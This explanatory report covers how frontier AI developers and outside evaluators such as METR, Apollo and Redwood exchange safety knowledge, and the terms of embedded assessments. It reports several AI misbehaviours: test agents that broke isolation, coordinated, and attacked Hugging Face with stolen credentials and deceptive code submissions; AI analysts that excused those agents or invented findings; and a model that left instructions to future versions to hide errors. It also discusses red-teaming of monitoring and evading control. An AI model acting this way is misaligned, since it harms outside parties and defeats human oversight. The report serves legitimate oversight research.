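# How Safety Practice Moves Between AI Developers and External Safety Organisations

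## What knowledge moves between AI developers and outside safety organisations?

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their own staff test new models for dangerous abilities, build safeguards and decide whether a model is safe enough to release. Since 2023, some developers have let external safety organisations take part in this work. These nonprofits, companies and government institutes have tested models before release, criticised draft risk assessments and attacked the systems that developers use to monitor their own AI agents. In 2026, METR, a nonprofit evaluator, reported two such exercises, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, each lasting three weeks.

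The usual argument for letting outsiders in is that nobody should have to take a company's word for the safety of its own product, but the two sides also learn from each other. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that an auditor who works with several companies can notice patterns across them and pass good safeguards from the more mature developers to the less mature. They are describing what auditing could do, and they have a stake in it. Brundage works at AVERI, which belongs to a forum of evaluation organisations, and his co-authors include staff of METR and Apollo Research, two of the main evaluators.

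### Who the parties are, and what each one lacks

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues estimated that the whole outside field, across nonprofits and government institutes, probably had only a few hundred dedicated full-time staff. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do without human help, had between 21 and 50 of them. It began as the evaluations team of another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center (ARC). Apollo Research, with 15 to 20 staff, looks for deception by models. SecureBio assesses biological risks. Redwood Research studies how to keep control of AI systems that might work against the people running them. Commercial assessors include Irregular, which specialises in cyber risks, and Gray Swan and Haize Labs, which try to break models' safeguards.

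Two government bodies matter most, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). They do similar testing, but CAISI has a much smaller budget. UK AISI reports more than 100 technical staff and a budget of £66 million a year, which makes it larger than any of the nonprofits.

Developers know things that outsiders mostly don't about how they made a model and what surrounds it, including the training data, internal test results, monitoring, undisclosed incidents and plans for the next release. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are developers, concedes that this knowledge, though deep, leaves gaps. Machine-learning engineers may write a biological weapons test that actually measures general microbiology, and it may take a biologist to notice. Someone who has attacked real networks can tell whether a hacking exercise tests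 offensive skill or puzzle-solving. Some relevant knowledge is classified, so a company may be unable to obtain it.

The Forum divides outsiders' contributions into confirmation (checking the developer's own tests and reasoning), robustness (testing the same safety claim by different methods) and supplementation (providing expertise the developer lacks). This description comes from the developers themselves and is fairly favourable to them. Brundage and colleagues add a less flattering reason to involve outsiders. Safety teams are under pressure to approve launches on schedule, and members of a close-knit team can persuade each other to dismiss their doubts.

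Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that the need for secrecy limits what both sides can share. Developers want to protect their systems, and evaluators want to protect their held-out tests, meaning questions that the developer has never seen. If those questions enter the training data, the next model may score well because it was trained on them. This is a current concern because, according to Brundage and colleagues, companies often decline to promise that they won't train on evaluation data. One technical solution is to run the test inside sealed hardware that hides the model from the evaluator and the test from the developer. OpenMined, which makes privacy software, has tried this with Anthropic and UK AISI, though so far only on small systems that are not in commercial use.

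### Explicit and tacit knowledge

Some of what the two sides know is explicit knowledge, which one person can write down and another can use without the two meeting. Examples include test methods, tables of results and incident records. The two sides also have tacit knowledge, which people gain by doing the work and which documents don't fully convey, such as a sense of when a model is underperforming because the test setup is broken.

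Explicit knowledge has moved both ways, and these exchanges are fairly well documented. For its pilot report on the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might sabotage the company's work, Anthropic gave METR evaluation results, deployment information and descriptions of its safeguards. Outside reviewers sent OpenAI critiques and recommendations after seeing earlier drafts of its risk assessment for gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. METR published a summary of its recommendations, with OpenAI's follow-up, in October 2025.

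Tacit knowledge is harder to observe. The best early sign of it passing from a developer to an outsider is Anthropic's remark that collaborating with METR required "significant science and engineering support on our end". Presumably Anthropic's staff had to help METR's staff get useful work out of an unreleased model. AI Lab Watch, a blog that tracks developers' safety practices, quotes the remark with some irritation, noting that Anthropic had not explained what the support was and questioning why sharing ordinary access through an interface should be hard. Some know-how probably passed between the two organisations, but outsiders cannot tell how much.

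There is a clearer case of knowledge moving in the opposite direction, from an outside organisation to a developer. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks red-teaming part of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents, which means attacking them as an adversary would, and had found several new vulnerabilities. The list of vulnerabilities is explicit knowledge, but the skill of finding them is tacit, and the Frontier Model Forum says the results of such attacks depend heavily on the tester's skill and creativity. Anthropic's engineers could have picked up some of that skill by watching. To tell whether they did, one would want to know whether they found the next vulnerabilities themselves, which the list doesn't show.

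### Secondment, paired review and shared tools

Knowledge of both kinds travels through three main channels.

Secondment is a period in which a person works inside another organisation while still employed by their own. It is best suited to sharing tacit knowledge, because the visitor sees how people actually work. The forms of access that Brundage and colleagues list include sitting in on meetings, following a workflow from start to finish, and talking casually with employees. These produce few documents, but they let a visitor compare written policy with everyday practice. METR's list of its own work up to November 2026 includes two short stays of this kind: the one at Anthropic, and three weeks that a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent testing OpenAI's monitoring. In both, the outsiders went to the developer. Secondment is hard to scale because a field of a few hundred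 people can't put someone in every team, and much of what a visitor learns leaves with them.

In a paired review, the developer's staff and outsiders examine the same evidence or draft, exchange questions and record where they disagree. METR has published five reviews of Anthropic's reports on the risks of its models since October 2025, the longest series of this type in its list. The knowledge shared is mostly explicit, but the discussion also reveals each side's judgement, such as why one thinks a result is reassuring and the other doesn't. The Frontier Model Forum says that reviews of a whole safety argument work best with enough time and repeated feedback between reviewer and developer. It also acknowledges that documents describe how a company meant a safeguard to work, so a reviewer who only reads them may never find out how it behaves under stress.

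Shared tools are software, test sets and reporting formats that both sides use. They suit explicit knowledge, and they spread it more cheaply than people can, because a hundred teams can download the same package. UK AISI has published an open-source framework for running evaluations. Anthropic's *Red teaming and model evaluations* describes the company giving away data from its own red-teaming, including one dataset with hundreds of thousands of downloads. (Downloads measure reach. They don't reveal what anybody did with the data.)

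A tool can be surprisingly hard to use without the people who built it. BIG-bench is a public collection of 204 evaluations by more than 450 contributors. Anthropic has plenty of engineers, but it found that just installing BIG-bench on its own systems took significant engineering effort. The code contained the whole method but not the know-how needed to run it elsewhere.

Repeating a shared test can also reveal tacit knowledge, such as choices the developer's team made without realising it. According to the Frontier Model Forum, outsiders who follow a developer's documented procedure often find errors in the original run, or discover that the model reacts to small changes in wording that the developer's team had never tried.

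In practice, projects combine these channels. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed AI agents working inside AI developers, drew on tests of models that the participants shared, information they supplied and findings from an embedded red-teaming exercise.

### Levels of access

How much outsiders can learn through any of these channels depends on what the developer lets them see. Brundage and colleagues distinguish four levels of access.

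| Level | What the evaluator can see or do |
|---|---|
| Black-box | Send the system inputs and study its outputs, as a customer could |
| Grey-box | See some of the workings as well: the reasoning a model writes out before it answers (its chain of thought), the probabilities behind its choice of words, or some of its internal activity |
| White-box | See all the internal activity, the architecture and the weights, which are the numbers that a model learns in training |
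| Outside-the-box | See training data, source code, logs, documents and records of how the company is organised; use "helpful-only" versions, which have few or no safety restrictions; train the model further |

White-box access includes grey-box access, which includes black-box access. Outside-the-box access is separate from these, so an evaluator could read a company's incident reports without access to the model's weights.

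Evaluators can answer different questions at each level of access. Suppose a model refuses to help with a cyberattack. An evaluator with black-box access to the public version learns that the refusal holds up against the tricks they tried. To learn what the model could do if someone got past the refusal, they need a helpful-only version. No amount of testing one model can settle whether the company is running a riskier one internally. Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error when an evaluator draws a wrong conclusion about the company from a correct finding about the thing they examined. To avoid this error, evaluators need documents, decision records and conversations with staff.

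The paper links auditors' access to how much confidence an audit deserves, using four "AI Assurance Levels". At the lowest level, auditors spend a few weeks to a few months on the audit, rely mainly on querying the model, and largely accept what the company tells them. They can catch dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out. At the next level, auditors spend months on the work and have grey-box access, internal safety documents and interviews across several departments. They can find gaps between what a policy requires and what staff do, at least in the areas they sample. The top two levels are meant to detect deliberate deception, and Brundage and colleagues think neither is feasible yet. They count METR's review of Anthropic's first sabotage report among the earliest audits to reach the lowest level.

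Practice in January 2026 fell well short of even the second. Most evaluators had the same access as any member of the public. Early access to an unreleased model rarely began more than a few weeks before launch. The deepest nonprofit pilots the paper identified added chain of thought, helpful-only versions, a limited set of internal documents, private confirmations of particular facts and one staff interview. In black-box testing, providers sometimes swapped in a weaker model when their servers were busy, without telling the evaluator, or updated the model halfway through a test. METR published its account of the three-week stay at Anthropic about two months after the paper came out, so this picture was soon out of date for at least one evaluator and one developer.

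### The pilots of 2023

METR's *Update on ARC's recent eval efforts* (17 March 2023) was the evaluations team's first public account of its work on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. Beth Barnes, who led the team, wrote that ARC was "partnering" with the two companies as a third-party evaluator. The team wanted to know whether a model could gain resources on its own and evade human control.

After the team had become METR, it published a correction because many readers had taken this work for an audit. METR wrote that nobody should consider it to have "audited" GPT-4 or Claude, and described the work as informal pilots of what an audit might involve, or research collaborations. All of it took place under non-disclosure agreements. METR had no right or responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what it found, and there was no formal expectation that the findings would affect the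 decision to release.

ARC's access was also limited. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 (the document that describes a model's properties and risks), ARC tested several early versions but could not fine-tune them (train them further on particular tasks). It also did not get the version that OpenAI released, which could handle longer texts and solve problems better. Both improvements were relevant to the abilities ARC was testing for. OpenAI concluded that a reliable judgement about the final model would require ARC to test that model and do its own fine-tuning.

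Still, the pilots gave a small outside team early practice on unreleased frontier models, and gave two developers a first look at how outsiders would test for this danger. The access then seems to have lapsed. AI Lab Watch later found no sign that METR had received special access since the first half of 2023, although many people in AI safety assumed that it had a standing arrangement with the companies. In its correction, METR similarly said that it wanted formal agreements with guaranteed access but did not yet have any.

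## What can outside evaluators learn from a short stay inside a developer?

The 2023 pilots gave outsiders some time with unreleased models but little view of the companies developing them. An embedded assessment adds that view by giving evaluators roughly the same access to a developer's systems, people and documents as its own staff who do similar risk assessments. The evaluators usually work in the developer's offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two early cases. In one, the METR researcher spent three weeks at Anthropic; in the other, a team from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI.

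The paper, whose authors mostly work at the AI policy research institute GovAI, lists five expected benefits of such stays: tighter security, a view of risks that depend on internal systems, deeper and more flexible inquiry, earlier discovery of vulnerabilities, and faster response to incidents. It also lists three challenges: the exposure of trade secrets, legal and reputational risk, and the time required. It argues that the benefits are substantially larger and that developers should start now. The two stays allow a first check on that view, but both were small, and most public information about them comes from the evaluators themselves.

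### Three weeks at Anthropic

METR researcher David Rein went to Anthropic to attack its monitoring of AI agents. According to METR's *Red-teaming Anthropic agent monitoring* (2026), he had "substantial access" to the relevant systems and information, and Anthropic's staff answered his questions and gave him feedback throughout. He found previously unknown weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed.

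Rein wrote a 26-page report for Anthropic. Some of his METR colleagues received a redacted version, and METR published further findings in May 2026. Rein also left test material that METR expected would help improve the monitoring. METR also wanted to work out how to embed an evaluator in a developer.

This was a pilot, and one person with three weeks could examine only a subset of Anthropic's systems. Because of the redactions, METR as an organisation also learned less than Rein did. That is a drawback if evaluators are to carry good practice from one developer to the next, as Brundage and colleagues hope.

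### Six days at OpenAI

The stay at OpenAI was an investigation of an incident that had already happened. In July 2026 the company was running ExploitGym, a set of tasks that test whether AI agents can exploit software flaws. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from each other, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood and was on contract to METR.

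OpenAI asked for the investigation, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). On 29 July, OpenAI and the evaluators agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did, how they reasoned, whether they worked together and whether they hid their actions. The agreement left out whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the agents had got into its systems, how training had produced the behaviour, and whether OpenAI's own investigation and repairs were adequate. OpenAI set the period to be examined as 26 June to 13 July, though nearly everything the evaluators read dated from 7 July or later.

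The visit was planned to last two days. The evaluators started with about 285 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and raw chain of thought. OpenAI had picked these by searching for signs of the intrusion. In their first report, the evaluators raised questions about how OpenAI had put the data together, so the company invited them back for two days in early August. They noted gaps in the data in their second report, and OpenAI invited them back again in the middle of the month. This time it gave them 1,196 transcripts from a simpler search for agents that had used the message board. Some of these were also in the first set.

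To check how complete their transcripts were, the evaluators drew 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They concluded that they had transcripts from the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity. Some of those transcripts had gaps, so they estimated that the transcripts recorded a bit over 90% of the activity itself.

The evaluators could not query the internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents involved in the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model and closed it to its own researchers as well. The evaluators could read what the model had done, but they couldn't rerun it under different conditions to see what changed its behaviour.

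They also had far more text than three people could read, and most transcripts were very long, so they handed much of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available OpenAI model. These agents produced well over a thousand pages. They missed a large amount of data when drafting one figure, and one of them invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They could also be oddly sympathetic to the agents they were studying. One attacking agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent-looking description. The AI analyst that wrote this up did not make clear that the act was malicious and deceptive. A second, asked to review the case, replied that the first may have been too harsh, since the other agents on the message board had approved the submission.

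GPT-5.6 Sol was itself the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack, and Wijk and colleagues wrote that they could not rule out that it had misled them. They also judged that without AI help they could not have done the investigation in the time they had.

This affects some of their conclusions more than others. They could test the coverage of the data they used to count the agents involved. Their account of why the agents joined the attack is weaker, because an AI analyst sorted 100 of them by motive and nobody had time to check the sorting carefully.

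The evaluators gave OpenAI a private report and published their findings on 26 August. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the evaluators' assessment informed the company's own analysis.

### The security argument for working on site

Charnock and colleagues regard deeper access to sensitive information as the main benefit of an embedded assessment, largely on security grounds. To let an outsider test a private model remotely, a developer often has to open a connection over the internet and issue credentials for it. Anyone who steals the credentials gets the same access. Deeper access lets an evaluator see a model's internal activity or train it further, so a thief might be able to copy the weights, remove safety controls or plant a hidden flaw. A developer that distrusts the evaluator's security therefore has good reason to offer less access.

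If the evaluator works on the developer's machines in the developer's building, much less information has to leave the building. Other industries already do this. When the European Central Bank inspects a bank, the bank must give the inspectors a lockable room and read-only access to the relevant systems.

METR's experience shows the risk of remote access. In August METR (2026) reported that a thief had stolen one of its access keys in March and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. The key gave access only to public models, and METR believes the thief saw no sensitive information. A METR researcher with no access to sensitive material had put the key on a personal cloud server, behind a login check that had failed unnoticed.

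METR took so long to notice the theft because its evaluations routinely use enormous amounts of computing, which made heavy use look normal. The developer had also given METR the credits for free, so there was no natural limit on spending. A month before the theft, METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) described strict login rules, approved devices and a private network for reaching models. These controls do little to protect a key once somebody has copied it to a server they don't cover.

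The theft is suggestive but not strong evidence for working on site, because METR keeps the credentials for private models behind separate barriers, and as far as it knows those barriers held. An attack in May was closer to what developers fear. Hackers who may have been looking for access to frontier models probed METR's public services, and in the same period a bug left some sensitive model output reachable through one of those services. METR thinks the hackers never found the bug, which an independent security researcher discovered and reported.

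Remote evaluators already receive some sensitive access. The credentials METR says it may hold include keys to non-public models and to models without their usual safeguards. So the security argument is best read as a case for letting outsiders see more on site than they could remotely, and it doesn't show that remote testing has to stop.

One drawback of working on site is that evaluators lose access to the evidence when they leave. Wijk and colleagues added a few episodes to their report after leaving OpenAI, when they could no longer check the data. In one case, they could not confirm that an agent had carried out a risky experiment it had promised the other agents. In another, they had to reconstruct a message from two fragments.

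### What being inside added

Some risks depend on how a company runs its agents day to day, including the jobs and permissions it gives them and how it monitors them. A developer could copy this setup for remote evaluators, but Charnock and colleagues point out that the evaluators would struggle to tell whether the copy was faithful, and that it would soon be out of date.

The Anthropic stay is decent evidence for their view, since Rein tested the company's own systems and found weaknesses it had not known about. But nobody gave a second evaluator the same task remotely, so it is unclear how much his findings depended on being there and how much on his own skill.

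At OpenAI the evaluators had much less contact with running systems. They could not access the company's infrastructure data directly and relied on what its staff extracted for them. They used OpenAI's office mostly as a secure place to read, but they could also ask staff questions there, and they spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. The visits also gave them time to correct mistakes. For example, they had assumed that "PHASEONE", a term that recurred in the agents' messages, was a project stage, and learned on their third visit that it was an agent's name.

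The return visits are also the best evidence that a stay can adapt to what evaluators find. The first set of transcripts came from a search for known signs of the intrusion, which can easily miss agents doing something nobody thought to look for. The evaluators noticed the problem, wrote it down and got better data. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that remote evaluators can also ask for more data, and claim only that asking is easier on site. OpenAI also decided, both times, whether the evaluators could come back.

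The fixes at Anthropic are the most concrete benefit of either stay, but it is much harder to say whether they prevented an incident. Anthropic later disclosed that models in cybersecurity tests had reached the internet through misconfigured test environments and broken into the systems of three organisations. METR's account of Rein's work does not mention test environments. A short stay can improve the systems an evaluator examines but leave a serious problem elsewhere in the company unfixed.

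Charnock and colleagues also expect outsiders to respond faster to an incident if they are already in place when it happens. Neither stay tests this directly, but the one at OpenAI suggests what can delay evaluators who aren't. The attack on Hugging Face ended on 13 July, and the evaluators reached their agreement with OpenAI 16 days later. OpenAI's filters against hacking requests then hindered their analysis until the company let them use the model without the filters. By the third visit, OpenAI had also raised the amount of text they could process per minute tenfold. Evaluators who had worked there before might have arranged both changes in advance.

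A three-week test of OpenAI's monitoring, listed in METR's *Updates* under 22 October 2026, may give the next investigation at the company a better starting point.

### What it costs, and who bears the risk

An evaluator inside a company may overhear conversations, see systems outside the agreed scope, and hear things that staff would never put in writing. Charnock and colleagues include tacit knowledge in what could leak, such as how engineers approach security problems or get better performance out of agents. This is awkward because tacit knowledge is also what a stay passes on best. They suggest limiting and logging the evaluators' access, having them work on the company's devices, and making them wait before joining a competitor.

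In both stays, the visible protection for confidential information was a limit on what the reports could disclose. Rein's colleagues saw only a redacted version of his report. The private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public report, so the evaluators paraphrased others. OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. Wijk and colleagues stated that, apart from the redactions they had marked, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

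Developers may also worry about what evaluators will find. An evaluator's records can end up in court. For example, a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to produce a consultant's report on a data breach. While assessments are voluntary, companies can avoid this risk by refusing them. Charnock and colleagues reply that developers will largely have to accept it, since the purpose of an assessment is to find problems. They suggest ways to ease these concerns, including letting the developer check facts and publish a response. They also mention a clause that would let a developer withdraw before publication, which would protect its reputation but remove most of the public benefit.

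At OpenAI this worry influenced the evaluators. Wijk and colleagues wrote that they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their conclusions. They were frank about this influence, but it is more troubling than the limit on excerpts because readers cannot tell which passages would otherwise have been different.

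A commenter on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, argued that *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* could not be called independent because future access depended on OpenAI's goodwill. That goes somewhat too far. The evaluators used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models, but they took no fee, and their report was not flattering to the company. A stronger objection is the report's narrow scope. The evaluators had agreed not to judge whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, which many readers would most have wanted to know.

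The last drawback is the time required. Charnock and colleagues expect the burden to be heavier for evaluators than for developers, because so few organisations can do this work. OpenAI's staff had to extract data and answer questions in the middle of their own investigation. But the evaluators had at most 18 person-days on site for material that would have taken far longer to read, and they thought a competent human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the AI analysts' errors. Shorter stays and smaller teams would ease the burden but make the review less thorough. Charnock and colleagues instead recommend continuous assessment with detailed public reports at least every quarter, which would take much more of evaluators' time.

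## What terms govern the longer placements inside Anthropic and OpenAI?

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging the AI industry to improve its models more slowly. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that the first step of his plan was to put independent evaluators inside the developers. Amodei committed Anthropic to this whether or not its rivals followed, and Charnock and colleagues note that he promised an ongoing arrangement, unlike the short stays earlier in the year. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge the same day.

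Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. Amodei said they should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed a few days later that they should have "editorial independence". At the end of the month both companies also signed a voluntary White House accord, which included a pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The companies and the evaluators still had to negotiate the details of these pledges.

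### The dispute over publication

A developer can control an outsider's report through a publication veto, which lets it stop the report, or a redaction right, which lets it remove specified information. In mid-October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control of this kind. Two people familiar with the talks said that both companies were still asking for strict editorial control on 5 October, about three weeks after the pledges. One of them said that Anthropic's position with some evaluators had begun to shift by 8 October.

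Both companies disputed parts of this. Anthropic said the description didn't fit all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and what they published, but it reserved the right to approve new evaluators' reports while those evaluators learned how its models work. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

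OpenAI's distinction is real but may make little difference in practice. Reuters had seen a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. If the developer also decides what is confidential, and defines it broadly, it can remove most of a report without vetoing it.

METR and Redwood Research's pilot test of OpenAI's monitoring, from 21 July to 11 August, shows where negotiations over terms started. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI staff accompanied the two researchers on site, and that the researchers worked on company devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. The evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions, so readers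 cannot tell whether something important is missing. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future.

РБК-Україна's *Контроль замість безпеки*, a Ukrainian summary of the Reuters story, states that OpenAI changed the evaluators' report on the earlier investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. According to the summary, OpenAI removed non-public information and also altered the report's structure, tone and emphasis. The evaluators maintained that their main conclusions had survived. If the summary is accurate, OpenAI's influence went beyond protecting secrets, since a company rarely needs to change a report's tone to keep its methods confidential.

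The companies have a serious reason for wanting some control. They told evaluators they feared that people working inside would carry proprietary information to rivals. The measures under discussion included having the developer's staff watch evaluators work and barring an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Both companies were also preparing for possible stock market listings, at valuations that depend partly on their technical lead.

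The same information can be both a trade secret and evidence about risk. Suppose a model does well on a test of whether it resists being shut down. John Steidley of Palisade Research argues that an outsider needs the training data to find out whether the developer had trained the model to pass that test, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*. Developers guard their training data closely. An evaluator who can't see it may report a good result that means very little. If evaluators can see the data but can't describe it, readers have to take much of what they report on trust.

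More than 200 researchers outside the companies signed an open letter calling for fully independent assessments, broad access to models and protection for evaluators against retaliation. On 14 October METR proposed that developers let evaluators interview staff privately, publish promptly, and disclose redactions and limits on their access. Anthropic announced its own terms the next day.

### Anthropic's terms

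Six METR employees now have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* lists customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture as off limits. Otherwise, Anthropic's staff may share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk, the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that the company is encouraging staff to do so.

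Under these terms, an engineer can tell METR about a problem unless there is a reason not to. A narrower agreement would require the engineer to get permission first.

Architecture is the most debatable exclusion. According to Clubic, Anthropic withholds it because the evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it will generally try to share architectural details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. METR can probably answer many questions about risk without these details. But a change in architecture can affect how much of a model's reasoning its developers can read, and METR might not know to ask about it.

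METR may publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic has given up any veto, though it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes the company as saying that METR may publicly describe the redactions and say whether it thinks they were justified, provided it doesn't reveal what they cover. This goes much further than the summer pilot at OpenAI.

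It matters a lot how narrow the redaction categories are, and the accounts differ on what they contain. UA.News gives customer data, privileged information and architecture as examples of what Anthropic may redact, while Reuters and Infobae describe the same three as things METR doesn't see in the first place. Anthropic also regards details of its computing power and training as commercially sensitive. Redacting these details could be harder to avoid, because they help show how fast a model's abilities are growing and how it acquired them.

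In return, the METR team has accepted binding agreements and works apart from the rest of METR. Even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work. This separation addresses concerns about leaks, but it limits what METR learns more than the redactions to David Rein's report did. Most of what the six team members learn will presumably reach their colleagues only when it becomes public, so METR's staff at OpenAI will get little direct help from them.

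METR is the only organisation with this much access. Anthropic has set up three tiers:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrow investigation | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; the evaluator may publicly dispute redactions |
| Third (METR) | Close to that of an employee | Similar rights to the second tier |

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, the company's written case about how dangerous its models are. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights afterwards. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, which already has a commercial partnership with Anthropic, and has held early talks with Hugging Face.

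Anthropic has published four conditions that outside evaluators of frontier models should meet. They need expertise, including the ability to spot when a test has failed because the model is only pretending to behave well. They also need financial and operational independence from the developer, access that extends to training and safeguards, and freedom to publish. An evaluator in the first tier doesn't meet the last condition, because Anthropic has kept the right to approve the whole report and can refuse to let it publish. Caution may be justified with SecureBio's subject, since a detailed review of safeguards against biological weapons could help someone get round them, but a list of forbidden details would deal with that danger.

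Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators stationing examiners inside the largest banks, but concedes that the comparison is imperfect. The most important difference is that Anthropic chose METR and no law obliges it to keep METR there, whereas a bank can't choose or remove its examiners, because they work for a regulator with legal authority over it.

### OpenAI's first phase

A month later, on 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, which it calls embedded assessors. Each has its own question to study, and OpenAI gives it the access that question requires. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data, monitoring systems and model versions saved at different points in training.

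METR has the most open-ended task, which is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. (In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score.) *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of the terms. METR can sample saved versions of the model, records of its attempts at tasks, and the logs of OpenAI's own monitoring for misalignment. It sets its own priorities and can change them as it goes, so it may find failures that nobody at OpenAI had thought to test for, but it can't follow a lead into another run. OpenAI and METR have also agreed in outline on a second assessment, of whether OpenAI's monitors would recognise misaligned behaviour, but they were still discussing its scope when the plan became public.

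Transluce will examine whether the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after training are good enough. It also plans to study in 2027 how OpenAI uses the results to decide whether a model is ready for release, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026). This is the only announced task that directly examines a management decision. The second study may reveal more than the first, because a company can have excellent tests and still release a model that failed them.

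Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. Its researchers will watch training runs and help OpenAI find and correct unwanted behaviour. The findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz, who mentions a report that OpenAI once considered buying Goodfire, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. That seems right, so the arrangement shouldn't count for much as independent scrutiny. It may still be useful, because an outside specialist who helps to debug a training run can pass on more know-how than an auditor who keeps their distance.

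### Apollo's four claims

Apollo's terms are the best documented because Apollo published them. Six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will study subversion, meaning a model's covert attempts to undermine the controls on itself or its successors. This concern has some basis in OpenAI's own finding, reported in UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, that during training GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions telling future versions of itself to hide errors and misbehaviour from users.

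Apollo will assess four claims:

1. Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its controls.
2. Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring out subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion while OpenAI used them internally.
4. If a model reasoned its way to subversion, OpenAI could detect the reasoning.

The first report will deal with training incentives and the second with the other three claims. All four are hard to confirm because each is a claim that something is absent or would be noticed. A single clear case of a model sabotaging its monitor would refute the third claim, but months of clean records would support it only as far as the records are complete. Passing a test is also weak evidence for the second claim, because earlier work by Apollo and OpenAI had shown that models may behave differently when they know they are being tested. To assess the fourth, Apollo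 would probably have to provoke subversive reasoning and see whether OpenAI's systems detect it.

For this work, Apollo gets relevant code and datasets and can query versions of a model saved during training. It also gets reinforcement learning records, including the model's scores and, where available, its written reasoning. This access is much greater than a model's public interface would offer, and it is directly relevant to the first claim.

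Apollo's access covers only the claims, models and periods that it and OpenAI have agreed on. OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has promised not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable. Apollo can suggest employees to talk to, but may talk only to those OpenAI has authorised. If anyone else at OpenAI approaches the Apollo team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

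OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion. Apollo can then explain how the redaction affects the conclusion and how far readers can judge it. Both reports will list the questions that Apollo couldn't assess. These terms are clear improvements on the summer pilot.

### How the attestation rule works

A separate rule in Apollo's agreement bars its staff from publishing what they learn in conversation unless they establish it independently or OpenAI formally attests that it is true. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits the conclusions.

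Suppose an Apollo evaluator is working on the first claim, that training gave the model no incentive to subvert its controls. An authorised engineer mentions that, for part of one training run, the automatic grader gave full marks to attempts in which the model had deleted its own error log. If this is true, training rewarded the model for hiding evidence. The evaluator wants to publish what the engineer said.

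They would first look for the episodes in the training records. If the run falls within the agreed models and periods, they can search for attempts with a deleted log and check the scores. Once they find them, the claim no longer depends on the engineer's word, so Apollo doesn't need an attestation. OpenAI could still ask Apollo to redact the records as confidential. Apollo would then publish its conclusion with less evidence and explain what difference the redaction makes.

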